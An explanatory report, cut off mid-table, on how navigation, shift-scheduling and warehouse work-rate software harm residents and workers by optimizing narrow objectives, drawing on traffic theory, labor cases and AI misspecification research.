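# Harms from navigation, shift-scheduling and work-rate software as evidence of misspecified objectives

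## How the software decides, and what misspecification means

A navigation app proposes a route to a driver. A shift-scheduling program draws up the shifts in a shop, restaurant or call center. A work-rate system counts the items each warehouse worker handles in an hour and compares the count with a standard. Each is designed to make some quantity, called its *objective*, as large or as small as possible: a driver's minutes on the road, an employer's wage bill, a worker's units per hour. The software usually also has *constraints*, which are limits it must respect whatever their effect on the objective, such as a closed road or a minimum rest between shifts.

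The software's decisions also affect people whom its objective does not measure. An *affected party* is anyone who bears the results of a system's decisions, whether or not they use the system. Examples include a resident of a street that drivers use as a shortcut and a cashier who comes in for two hours at lunchtime. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the objective people give a system and the outcomes by which they should judge it. AI safety researchers worry about this mismatch in far more capable systems. It is easier to study in routing, scheduling and work-rate software, which has long been in ordinary use and whose effects residents, workers, companies and courts have recorded.

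### Routes for one driver

A routing engine stores the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. Each link is a stretch of road and carries a weight. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) gives every link two weights: the time a car needs to cross it on an empty road, and the time it needs in current traffic. The proposed route is the path from origin to destination with the smallest total under current traffic. The engine handles a constraint, such as a road closure, by giving the link an extremely high weight so that no route uses it.

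One of their small examples shows that a slight change in travel time can redirect traffic. A direct road always takes 100 units of time. The alternative has two legs, each taking 49 units on empty roads and 51 in traffic. It is faster than the direct road when the roads are empty, at 98 units, but slower in traffic, at 102. The software then sends every driver who asks for a route down the direct road. The totals count only travel time, so they would be the same if the direct road ran past a school.

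The travel times come from phone data and past traffic. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of a California freeway where cars typically travel at 65 miles per hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google Maps combines such patterns with live conditions to predict the traffic a driver will meet well into the trip. The choice of route also depends on road surface, road size, directness, the closures and speed limits that local governments supply, and the incidents that drivers report.

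So the objective is already more than travel time, and there is a good reason for that. Travel time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what is really wanted, and it turns out to be a loose one even for the driver. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared computed routes with the routes people actually drove. The fastest route matched the driver's route exactly in 39% of trips worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the figure to 43%. Google's researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people value from what they do: they adjusted the costs of road segments, using 110 million recorded trips, until the cheapest routes resembled the ones drivers had taken. That brought exact matches to about 50%. (The trips came from people who had the app's directions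 running, so some of the agreement may only reflect drivers doing as the app suggested.)

All of this work brings the objective closer to what the driver wants. The objective can include hills, safety and scenery, but only as far as drivers' own choices reveal a taste for them. Waze's *Get personalized navigation* help page explains that the app may favor main roads over back streets for drivers whose past trips suggest they would prefer them. A resident of a back street therefore gets some relief only where drivers happen to share the resident's preference, however much data the software has about drivers.

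The harm to the resident is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the decision. Jane Macfarlane, in an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*, describes a car waiting at a stop sign to cross a larger road. Planners chose a stop sign because traffic on the larger road was light. When apps send more cars along that road, the gaps close and the queue at the sign backs up into neighboring streets, while the drivers on the larger road notice nothing wrong. The harm falls on other drivers as well as residents, and the engine leaves it out of the calculation because it evaluates one trip at a time. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), writing from inside Google, confirm in *The power of collaboration* that the leading navigation products all route vehicles individually and that system-wide routing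 is "not yet present". When everyone takes their own quickest route, traffic tends toward what engineers call a user equilibrium, where no driver can save time by changing route alone.

### Shifts at the lowest wage cost

Scheduling software starts from a forecast. Workday, a supplier of personnel software, describes its forecasting engine in its product instructions, on the *Concept* page about labor demand. The engine predicts sales, foot traffic and transactions from past figures. A manager can adjust the prediction for a season or an event, then click a button to turn it into a staffing plan.

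That conversion can follow different rules. *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024) describes "productivity standards", under which the number of staff rises in a straight line with demand. If one cashier serves 20 customers an hour, 100 customers call for five cashiers. Under "economic standards", the planner assigns a cost to each worker and a reward to each unit of demand served, then picks the staffing level at which total reward exceeds total cost by the most. According to the paper, planners usually convert demand into staffing requirements without knowing what workforce is available. When a program later assigns people to shifts, the requirement for five cashiers between noon and two is already fixed, and nobody has checked whether five people want two hours' work.

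The assignment itself is a standard problem in optimization. In the version that *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses, the program chooses a value x for every pair of employee and shift, 1 if the employee works the shift and 0 if not. It then solves:

- minimize the sum of c × x over all employees and shifts, where c is what the employee costs per shift;
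- subject to at least d employees on each shift, where d is the forecast requirement;
- and subject to a minimum and maximum number of shifts for each employee.

Commercial products have more terms than this. Workday's *Concept* page on its optimization engine lists fixed constraints that include minimum rest between shifts, minimum and maximum shift length, meal rules and one shift per person per day. Within these constraints, the engine satisfies weighted objectives as far as it can. Workday's built-in ranking puts consistency from week to week first, labor cost sixth and workers' preferred days and times ninth and last. The product therefore does more than minimize cost, but the employer can change the ranking. According to Workday's *Set Up the Optimization Engine* instructions, an administrator can weight labor cost above every other objective, and a weight of zero makes the engine ignore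 a setting.

A small example shows the effect of these choices. A shop needs two workers from 9 to 12, five from 12 to 2 and two from 2 to 6, which adds up to 24 worker-hours. Everyone earns the same wage, and the example ignores meal breaks. One schedule that meets the requirement exactly has two people working from 9 to 6 and three more from 12 to 2. Someone with an hour's bus ride each way would spend four hours on that lunchtime shift and be paid for two of them.

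Now suppose the shop must give everyone at least four hours. If the two full-day shifts stay as they are, each of the three lunchtime workers gets two more hours, and the total rises from the exact match of 24 hours to 30. But some software, such as Workday's engine, sets the length, start and end of shifts itself, and a program that can do this can meet the four-hour minimum in 26 hours. With such a program, the shop saves only two hours by leaving its workers' needs out of the objective. The other four extra hours come from holding the full-day shifts fixed.

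| Schedule | Shifts | Paid hours | People with a two-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, full-day shifts | two 9–6, three 12–2 | 24 | 3 |
| Exact match, overlapping shifts | two 9–2, two 12–6, one 12–2 | 24 | 1 |
| Four-hour minimum, full-day shifts kept | two 9–6, three 12–4 | 30 | 0 |
| Four-hour minimum, all shifts redrawn | two 9–2, two 12–6, one 12–4 | 26 | 0 |

With a four-hour minimum, the shop cannot get below 26. Five people must work over lunch, but only two can start earlier and only two can stay later without creating surplus staff, so at least one person is needed only for the lunch peak.

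The two exact matches cost the same, so an objective that counts only wages scores them equally, even though three people get a two-hour shift under one and only one person does under the other. The program's tie-breaking rule determines which one the shop gets. Infor, another supplier, offers such rules, including choosing the lower-paid employee when all else is equal and choosing at random. It also offers a cap on closing shifts per person, which it calls a fairness rule.

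Redrawing the shifts costs the shop nothing, but it costs some workers pay. The two people who worked nine hours a day now work five or six. Someone who needs a full day's pay will prefer the first schedule, while someone who has to collect a child at three may prefer the second. The demand figures don't show which schedule would suit the staff better.

### Counting and comparing work

In a warehouse, by contrast, software counts, compares and displays, while the optimizing is done largely by managers who press for higher numbers and workers who speed up. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) described how Amazon measures people at stations with computers. The *rate* is the number of items or tasks expected of a worker per hour. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for storing goods and up to 450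 for picking them out. On a machine that heat-seals envelopes, the rate was 600, or one every six seconds, which comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

Amazon also tracks "takt time", the seconds between one scan and the next, and "unknown idle time", when a worker is logged off without a valid reason or logged on but inactive. Managers can monitor idle time during the shift. Some workers also see their rank. One received an on-screen message that her rate was 262.54 boxes an hour, 8th of 63 people in packing roles. The company sets the thresholds at which managers discipline workers who cannot keep up.

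Scans per hour are an imperfect proxy for useful work. The committee's staff recorded the case of a worker who had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the whole shift. The average included time he spent stretching, in the bathroom or dealing with a broken machine, so an equipment fault lowered his score. Scanner data can also support finer measures. The European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring* notice describes an indicator in Amazon's French warehouses that flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another that flagged ten minutes or more without a scan. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that supervisors could also look up the time of each scan and the number of items in the last hour. PPC Land reported that France's data-protection authority had ruled such indicators unlawful, but that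 the country's Council of State later reversed the finding.

Amazon disputes the word "quota". Weber (2024), in *California fines Amazon $5.9 million*, quotes a spokesperson who denied that the company has fixed quotas and said that it evaluates individuals over a long period, "in relation to how the entire site's team is performing". The California Labor Commissioner's office, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, said the employer itself described this as a "peer-to-peer evaluation system". If that is right, there is no pace at which everybody has done enough, because somebody is always slowest and the standard rises when the whole team speeds up. A fixed rate of 600 may be punishing, but a worker can at least reach it. CalMatters (2024) reported that workers at one of the California sites described the stress of moving targets and of trying not to be the slowest in the department.

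California responded by adding constraints without changing the objective. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* explains that employers may still set quotas, but that a quota is unlawful if it prevents meal or rest periods, use of the bathroom (including the walk there) or compliance with safety standards. This includes a quota so high that anyone who takes their breaks will miss it, even if nobody forbids the breaks.

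### Oversight, known trade-off or malfunction

The same kind of harm can have different causes, as the shop example illustrates. Perhaps nobody at the shop or the software company ever thought about very short shifts, and the program returned the first of several equally cheap schedules. The harm would then come from an oversight in the objective. Or perhaps the manager saw the 26-hour schedule and declined to pay for the two extra hours. That would be a *known trade-off*, a harm the operator knew about and accepted for the sake of the objective. Or perhaps the forecast treated one busy day, when a coach party stopped for lunch, as normal, and three people now come in to serve customers who never arrive. Bad data would then have caused the harm, and the objective could be sound.

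Google's routing paper contains an example of bad data. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. This marking gave the road a high penalty, so the engine ranked a long, narrow detour above it. Residents along the detour could reasonably have complained about through traffic, and their complaint would have looked like the usual one about navigation apps. But the remedy was to correct the data about the gate, which the learned weights did in effect by giving the gated segment a large bonus.

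ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* describes an alleged example of a known trade-off. An internal Amazon study found that two temporary policies, more time off and a pause in discipline for missed speed requirements, lowered injury risk, and it recommended making them permanent. According to company documents cited by the Senate committee, leaders refused because the change might "negatively impact" productivity. Amazon calls the main premise of the committee's report "fundamentally flawed". If the committee's account is accurate, better measurement would not have helped, because Amazon had already measured the policies' effect on injury risk.

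Different causes call for different remedies. Telling the operator may be enough to fix an oversight, but it won't change a trade-off the operator has already made. That takes a law, a price on the harm, or some bargaining power for the people harmed. An oversight also becomes a decision if the operator leaves it in place after residents have complained and the operator has understood them.

A known trade-off may not count as misspecification from the employer's point of view, because the shop wanted low wage costs and got them. The word "should" in the definition makes such cases hard to classify, since payroll data can't establish which outcomes people should use to judge a schedule. Anyone who calls a trade-off misspecified therefore has to name the standard, which might be the law, as with California's limits on quotas, the operator's own declared aims, or the interests of the people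 affected. An oversight is easier to classify because the operator, once told, would often agree that something was missing. A malfunction is not misspecification by any of these standards.

### What the evidence has to establish

To call a harm misspecification, an investigator needs to know what the system optimized, what harm followed, what would have happened otherwise and what the operator knew. All of this is known in few cases. *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (Huo, 2026) describes a case that shows which of these facts tend to be missing.

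LanguageLine Solutions, which employs phone and video interpreters, switched to scheduling software from NiCE in 2025. Interpreters then began to find unpaid "mandatory involuntary time off" in their schedules, sometimes when they returned from lunch. One full-time interpreter's income from the company fell 18% in a year, and a part-time colleague's pay fell by more than 70%. The harm is well documented, but less is known about the software's objective. NiCE's publicity stresses lower labor costs, and LanguageLine says it used the product to forecast volume and determine schedules, but neither statement gives the weights in use, which matter a good deal. Carlos Aramayo, a hotel workers' union president, told the Senate that burdensome cleaning routes were "not pre-ordained outcomes of the software" but management decisions. Workday's sliders are an example of his general point, since the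 supplier writes the defaults, an administrator resets them, and a store manager may change them again.

The case is weakest on what would have happened without the software. LanguageLine's business declined in the same year that the software arrived, and a company with fewer calls would have cut hours under any system. Daniel Schneider, a Harvard researcher who studies hourly work, calls the before-and-after comparison "super powerful". Such comparisons are unusual, but this one alone cannot show how much of the lost pay was due to the software and how much to the downturn. The pattern of the hours is better evidence than their number, because a fall in demand explains fewer hours more easily than it explains fragmented ones. Interpreters said that earlier cuts had not broken up their days, whereas now one of them had seven hours off followed by an hour and a half of work in the evening.

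A cleaner comparison needs the same place with and without the change. Arora and Kreidieh describe an experiment in which Google altered its routing in ten US cities on some days and not on others over six months, so that a bad month for traffic would affect both sets of days. Few employers have run a similar experiment on their work schedules, and for most workplace cases the comparison has to come from neighboring firms, payroll records or a change in the law.

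More than 200 interpreters signed a petition against the cuts in 2025, so LanguageLine almost certainly knew about the complaint after that. The company now acknowledges that schedules "have been more unpredictable than normal" and says it is calibrating the system to give staff more stability. If changing the settings is enough to restore stable hours while call volumes stay low, the downturn was not the only cause of the unpredictable schedules.

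## What theory predicts when an objective leaves people out

A mathematical model makes it easy to compare the same road network, or the same job, with and without the system in question. Nobody could observe LanguageLine's year both with and without the new software. A model's results hold only under its assumptions, which fit some of the real systems much better than others.

### A highway and a side street

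Suppose 4,000 drivers an hour travel from a suburb to a city center. The highway takes 10 + x/200 minutes when x cars an hour use it. A residential side street takes 15 + y/50 minutes when y cars use it, so an extra car slows the street four times as much as it would slow the highway. (The numbers are illustrative.)

At first the drivers know only the highway. All 4,000 take it, and the trip lasts 10 + 4,000/200 = 30 minutes. Then they get an app. The street takes 15 minutes when empty, so the app sends some of them down it, and drivers keep switching until both routes take equally long. With y drivers on the street, that happens when 10 + (4,000 − y)/200 = 15 + y/50, which gives y = 600. Every trip now takes 27 minutes. This is the *user equilibrium*, because no driver can save time by switching. All the drivers save three minutes compared with before the app, including the 3,400 who stay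 on the highway.

The *system optimum* is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers. In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) quote the traffic researcher Wardrop's definition, "The average journey time is a minimum," and add that real city traffic is probably closer to the user equilibrium.

Finding the optimum requires counting the delay each car causes others as well as its own travel time. One more car on the highway spends 10 + x/200 minutes there and delays each of the x others by 1/200 of a minute, so it adds 10 + x/100 minutes to the total. One more car on the street adds 15 + y/25 minutes. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, at y = 700. The highway then takes 26.5 minutes and the street takes 29.

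Perfect coordination among drivers would therefore send 100 more cars an hour past the houses than the app does. Each driver who leaves the highway speeds up the trip for thousands of others, and individual routing gives that benefit no weight.

Neither calculation includes the residents. Suppose each car on the street harms them as much as ten extra minutes on the road would harm a driver. With that harm counted, an extra car there adds 25 + y/25 minutes, and the best number of cars falls to 500. In general, if the harm is h minutes per car, the best number is 700 − 20h, which reaches zero when h is 35.

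| Traffic pattern | Cars on street | Highway trip (minutes) | Street trip (minutes) | Drivers' total (minutes) | Total including residents, at 10 minutes per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 0 | 30 | – | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| App (user equilibrium) | 600 | 27 | 27 | 108,000 | 114,000 |
| System optimum for drivers | 700 | 26.5 | 29 | 107,750 | 114,750 |
| Optimum with residents | 500 | 27.5 | 25 | 108,750 | 113,750 |

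If each car causes ten minutes of harm, the app still does more good than harm overall. It saves drivers 12,000 minutes an hour, so the harm from its 600 cars would have to reach 20 minutes per car to cancel the gain. Between 20 and 35 minutes, the app is worse than no app, although the best arrangement would still put some cars on the street. At five minutes, 600 cars would be exactly the right number, but only by coincidence.

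Economists' usual remedy is a toll that charges each driver for the delay they cause. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the number of cars on the road at the optimum by the extra time that one more car adds. This toll protects residents only if it includes the harm to them. In the example, the formula gives tolls worth 16.5 minutes on the highway and 14 on the street, so it pushes cars toward the houses. Counting the residents' ten minutes in the street's toll reverses this. The tolls become 17.5 minutes on the highway and 20 on the street, and 500 cars take the street.

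Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, point out that real road pricing works mainly by getting people to drive less, and that it affects wealthier drivers less. They propose recommendations instead, and show in simulation that a recommender can steer drivers who learn from experience toward the optimum. A recommender designed to minimize total driving time would send another 100 cars an hour down the side street.

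### How much individual routing can cost drivers

The *price of anarchy* is total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. In the example it is 108,000/107,750, or about 1.002. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if travel time on every road is a linear function of traffic, as it is here.

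Two roads are enough to reach that limit. One always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer people do. Nobody has a reason to choose the fixed-time road, so everyone spends an hour traveling. If half the drivers took the fixed-time road anyway, they would be no worse off, the other half would need only 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes.

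The limit depends on how sharply roads slow down as they fill. According to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), the limit rises to about 1.63 for quadratic travel-time functions and 1.90 for cubic ones, and there is no limit if travel time grows toward infinity as a road nears capacity. *Selfishness need not be bad* (2017) describes Roughgarden's result that the layout of the roads does not affect the worst case.

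The loss looks much smaller in models of actual cities. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) reports that, across five standard test networks, total travel time at the user equilibrium was between 1% (Anaheim) and 4% (Sioux Falls) above the optimum. Coordinating routes may therefore save drivers little time, at least on the networks researchers usually test. A price of anarchy this close to 1 is compatible with any amount of harm to residents, since both totals omit them.

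The theory also assumes that drivers judge travel time with perfect precision, which Roughgarden and Tardos themselves call unrealistic. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, let drivers accept routes slightly slower than the fastest. They string together ten copies of the two-road network and have each driver take the fixed road in exactly one of them. Every trip is then about 1% slower than the fastest one available, but 9% shorter than at the user equilibrium. An app could use that tolerance to shorten trips. But with linear delays, a 1% tolerance can also raise total travel time by up to roughly 10%, depending on the network, and sometimes tolerance barely reduces the total. In the highway example, 700 drivers would have to accept a trip about 9% longer than the alternative to cut the total by 0.2%.

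### When more information makes drivers slower

On some road networks where each driver picks the fastest route, adding a road can make everyone's trip longer. The mathematician Braess described such a network in 1968. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) gives his original numbers, which are easiest to follow as minutes. Six cars travel to the same destination by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes ten minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. The northern route begins with its narrow stretch, and the southern route ends with its narrow stretch. Before the new road is added, three cars take each route, and every trip lasts 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

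Now the city builds a road from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. It takes ten minutes plus one for every car. A northern driver who tries it needs 30 minutes for the first narrow stretch, 11 for the new road and 40 for the second narrow stretch, or 81 in all. That saves two minutes, but the southern narrow stretch now has four cars on it, and the three southern drivers need 93 minutes. One of them switches to the new road and cuts the trip to 92 minutes. All six trips then take 92 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching routes alone. They would all have shorter trips if the city closed the road. In a simplified version that Roughgarden and Tardos analyze, the new road raises the trip from 1.5 units of time to 2, a ratio of 4/3, which is the most that the linear limit allows.

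Live traffic information does not prevent this. Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated individual cars on Braess's network and let drivers choose routes from their own past trips or from predictions like those in an app. With either kind of information, drivers settled into the slow equilibrium. But in light traffic, the new road shortened trips.

For a driver, learning about a road is much like getting a new one. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) consider groups of drivers who know different roads. One group learns of more roads while the others' knowledge stays the same. The informational paradox occurs if the group that learned more has longer trips as a result.

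In their example, a town lies halfway to the destination. Two roads lead into the town, two lead out, and a bypass goes around it. Each group knows the bypass and one way through the town. When the larger group learns of the smaller group's road into town, it crowds onto that road. The smaller group moves to the bypass, which the larger group also uses, and slows it down. The larger group's travel time rises by a tenth, from 2.5 to 2.75 units.

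Acemoglu and colleagues proved exactly on which networks the paradox cannot occur. In a *linearly independent* network, every route has at least one road that no other route uses. The paradox cannot occur on such a network or on several of them joined end to end. On every other network, some set of delay functions produces it. The highway and the side street form a linearly independent network, so the app could not have hurt its users there. If everyone else already knows all the roads and only one group is catching up, the paradox also cannot occur on any network in which no two routes use the same road in opposite directions.

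Few real road networks belong to the class on which the paradox is impossible, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. This does not predict that it will occur in a particular city, because the delays that would produce it on a given network may not match those on the city's actual roads. The only harm included in the model is delay to drivers, so the theorem does not cover the noise in side streets that the paper's introduction mentions.

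In all of these models, a road can admit any number of cars. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) instead models two routes that can each admit only a limited number of cars an hour, and fewer once they become congested. Some drivers follow an app and the rest have fixed habits. Together the routes have enough capacity for everyone, but if many drivers use the app and follow it closely, more drivers may head for the faster route than it can admit, and a queue builds up at the entrance. Because that queue is on the shared approach road, it does not change which route is faster, and the app keeps recommending the full one.

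### Optimizing part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers the more general case of a machine whose objective covers only part of what a person cares about. The person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The machine receives a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another.

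Their first theorem is that, if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimization would not have converged, because the machine could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and score higher.

This can be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is harmful. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of overall value, optimization is guaranteed to end below that level if the floor on that attribute is low enough.

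In a simple example, a worker divides 100 units of time between scanning items and resting, and overall value is the square root of scanning time plus the square root of resting time. With 10 units of scanning and 90 of rest, the value is 12.6. A system that counts only scans keeps moving time from rest to scanning. Value rises to 14.1 at an even split, then falls to 10 when no rest is left, which is lower than where it started. An early improvement is therefore poor evidence that an objective is safe to pursue further. Value falls no further than 10 because the example counts having no rest as zero. If exhaustion led to injury, it would fall much further.

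Work rates fit the resource assumption best, since a minute of rest is a minute without scans. The side street fits it only partly, because using up its quiet stops helping drivers at 700 cars. Beyond that, more traffic there increases total driving time, so even software that minimized driving time perfectly would stop sending cars. The theorem does not predict the harm in the shop example, which came from a tie between equally cheap schedules. A constraint such as a four-hour minimum shift limits how bad the outcome can get, whatever the objective is.

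Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies:

- **Leave the omitted attributes as they are.** Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. On the side street this would mean no extra cars at all, and everyone would go back to 30 minutes, which is best only if each car does at least 35 minutes' worth of harm.
- **Keep updating the objective.** At regular intervals the person gives the machine a new proxy made up of whatever matters most at that moment, relative to the resources it uses. This guarantees improvement up to a point, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If it could run down an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the safest policy would be to switch it off at once.

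With both remedies together, the process converges on the best possible state if the person includes the most and least valuable attributes each time and the machine keeps everything else unchanged.

These guarantees assume that one person sees the whole state of the world, values all of it and controls the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work, but that is most of the problem in routing and scheduling. If the person who updates a navigation company's objective cares only about drivers, even weekly updates may never improve the side street. The theorem covers things that the person in charge values but fails to specify. It applies to an externality only if the overall value is defined as everyone's, and then it is unclear who should update the objective.

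In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it responds to everything people care about, but in a simplified way. They report Neth's objection that many proxies are of this kind. In one of their examples, a railway junction has four possible settings. A machine values three of them exactly as people do but gives the top score to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so it chooses the collision. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a related theorem that a small reward for an intermediate step can keep a machine at that step forever. Both results show that such errors are possible but don't measure how often they occur. Cross and colleagues favor limiting how hard a system optimizes, for example by having it choose at random from the best few percent of actions.

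### Workers with measured and unmeasured tasks

In a warehouse, people do much of the optimizing, and economists have modeled how incentives affect them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. They discuss teachers who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the design of rewards for AI closely related to this problem.

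Take two tasks, and suppose the employer can measure the first perfectly and the second not at all. The model then gives the best bonus for each unit of measured work as

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If an extra item scanned is worth $1 and displaces care worth 60 cents, the bonus should be 40 cents. If it displaces care worth more than $1, the employer should not reward speed at all.

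Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured task. When effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, any bonus for the measured task draws all effort to it, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works because people in the model willingly do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks.

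Weaker incentives help with managers and warehouse workers, who may use the slack to take care. Software won't do this on its own. If the weight on labor cost is lowered, a scheduling engine only shifts toward its other objectives, so someone has to write the missing consideration into the objective or the constraints. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are to assign the easily measured tasks and the rest to different people, and to restrict competing activities directly.

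The model describes the effect of a scan rate on attention well, but it describes the employment relationship less well. Many warehouse workers are disciplined for a low rate, whereas workers in the model earn a bonus for a high one, though slower workers end up worse off in both cases. More importantly, the employer in the model has to pay workers enough to make up for their effort, so their strain counts fully in the total that the best contract maximizes. If workers do not know the risk of injury, or cannot afford to refuse the job, they bear part of the harm without compensation and the employer has less reason to lower the rate.

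The employer in the model also foresees how workers will respond, so it would never damage something it valued by oversight. So when a company keeps a high work rate after learning that it causes injuries, either the company has misjudged its own interest or it values preventing the injuries less than it values the output. The Senate committee's account of Amazon, which Amazon disputes, suggests the second.

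### The size of the harm

Theory is weakest at predicting magnitudes. In the highway example, the best number of cars on the side street ranges from zero to 700 depending on the harm per car, which traffic theory cannot determine.

The example fixes the number of trips at 4,000, but a shorter trip attracts more drivers. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) models people who can stay at home if a trip is not worth the delay. On its single congested road, half of the potential drivers travel when there is no toll, although a third would be best. If the app's 27-minute trip attracted 750 more drivers an hour, both routes would take 30 minutes again. The original drivers would have gained nothing, and the side street would carry 750 cars an hour instead of none.

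Even among drivers, the result depends on how one adds up their losses. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) applies different tolls to a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips and finds that the toll at which inefficiency peaks depends on how the analyst compares groups of users. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) compares traffic patterns by their worst congestion, and the user equilibrium can do better than the system optimum by that measure.

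Simulations on real road maps can estimate how many cars an app moves onto a street, and experiments such as Google's in ten cities can measure changes in travel time. Estimating the harm each car does to the people who live on that street requires other evidence.

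## Simulations of navigation apps on real road networks

A simulation of city traffic combines a road map, a list of trips, a rule for how each driver picks a route, and a traffic model that calculates what happens when everyone drives at once. Researchers can rerun the same morning with more or fewer drivers following an app, which is impossible on real streets.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) based the trips in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* on GPS records of private cars in Florence, Milan and Rome. They divided each city into squares one kilometer across and estimated how many cars travel between each pair of squares in the busiest hour of the morning. They took the road network from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and simulated traffic with SUMO, an open-source program that moves each car along its route, makes it wait at traffic lights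 and slows it down in congestion. They then used a formula to calculate each car's CO2 emissions from its speed and acceleration. Other researchers calculate the user equilibrium for the whole network, as in the example of the highway and the side street, instead of simulating individual cars.

Simulations also need an assumption about how drivers without an app choose their routes. This is hard to observe because recorded trips include those of drivers who were using one, and research teams have made very different assumptions.

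### Off the freeway in Los Angeles

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016), from Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley, models drivers with and without navigation apps on a Los Angeles road network. It assumes that drivers without an app know little about low-capacity roads and stick to the big ones. More app use reduced the total miles driven but sharply increased traffic on the small roads. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), the researchers explain that the relative increase is so large because these roads carried little traffic to begin with.

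*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example from the same region. It models the I-210 freeway through Pasadena, with a main surface road on either side and demand of 27,500 vehicles an hour. When nobody has an app, most drivers stay on the slow freeway while the parallel roads flow freely. As more drivers use apps, traffic diverts until all three routes take equally long, which happens when about 17% of drivers use one. In the highway example, the same point comes at 15% (600 of 4,000 drivers). Beyond that point, another app user gains nothing by leaving the freeway, so in such a model a minority of drivers can produce the whole diversion.

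These models describe traffic that has settled into a steady pattern. To study an accident, Bayen used a program that simulates traffic as it changes. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) describes a talk in which he compared a blocked freeway when no drivers used apps and when 20% did, and congestion built up at the off-ramps when they did. But Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues, from Bayen's group, found a benefit in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a transportation network* (2024). They simulated individual cars and found that traffic as a whole flowed better when 30–60% of drivers let an app reroute them during the trip.

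### Onto the main roads in three Italian cities

Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for each simulated trip from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom (fastest, shortest and eco-friendly). They then had randomly chosen cars follow one service's routes, varying the share of these cars from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They ran each setting ten times in both light and heavy traffic, changing which cars followed the service.

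*Route diversity* is the number of road segments that at least one car uses. In the simulations, it rose slightly at low adoption of navigation apps, by about 1% at most. It fell below its starting level once adoption reached between 25% and 50%, depending on the city and the service, and traffic concentrated on highways and main arterial roads, which make up about 6% of the network.

| City | Road segments in use at full adoption | Share of CO2 on main roads, from no adoption to full adoption | CO2 per car in heavy traffic |
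|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% fewer | 18% to 36% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 4–7% fewer | 10% to 26% | Down 19–22% at full adoption with Google and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% adoption with Mapbox and Bing |
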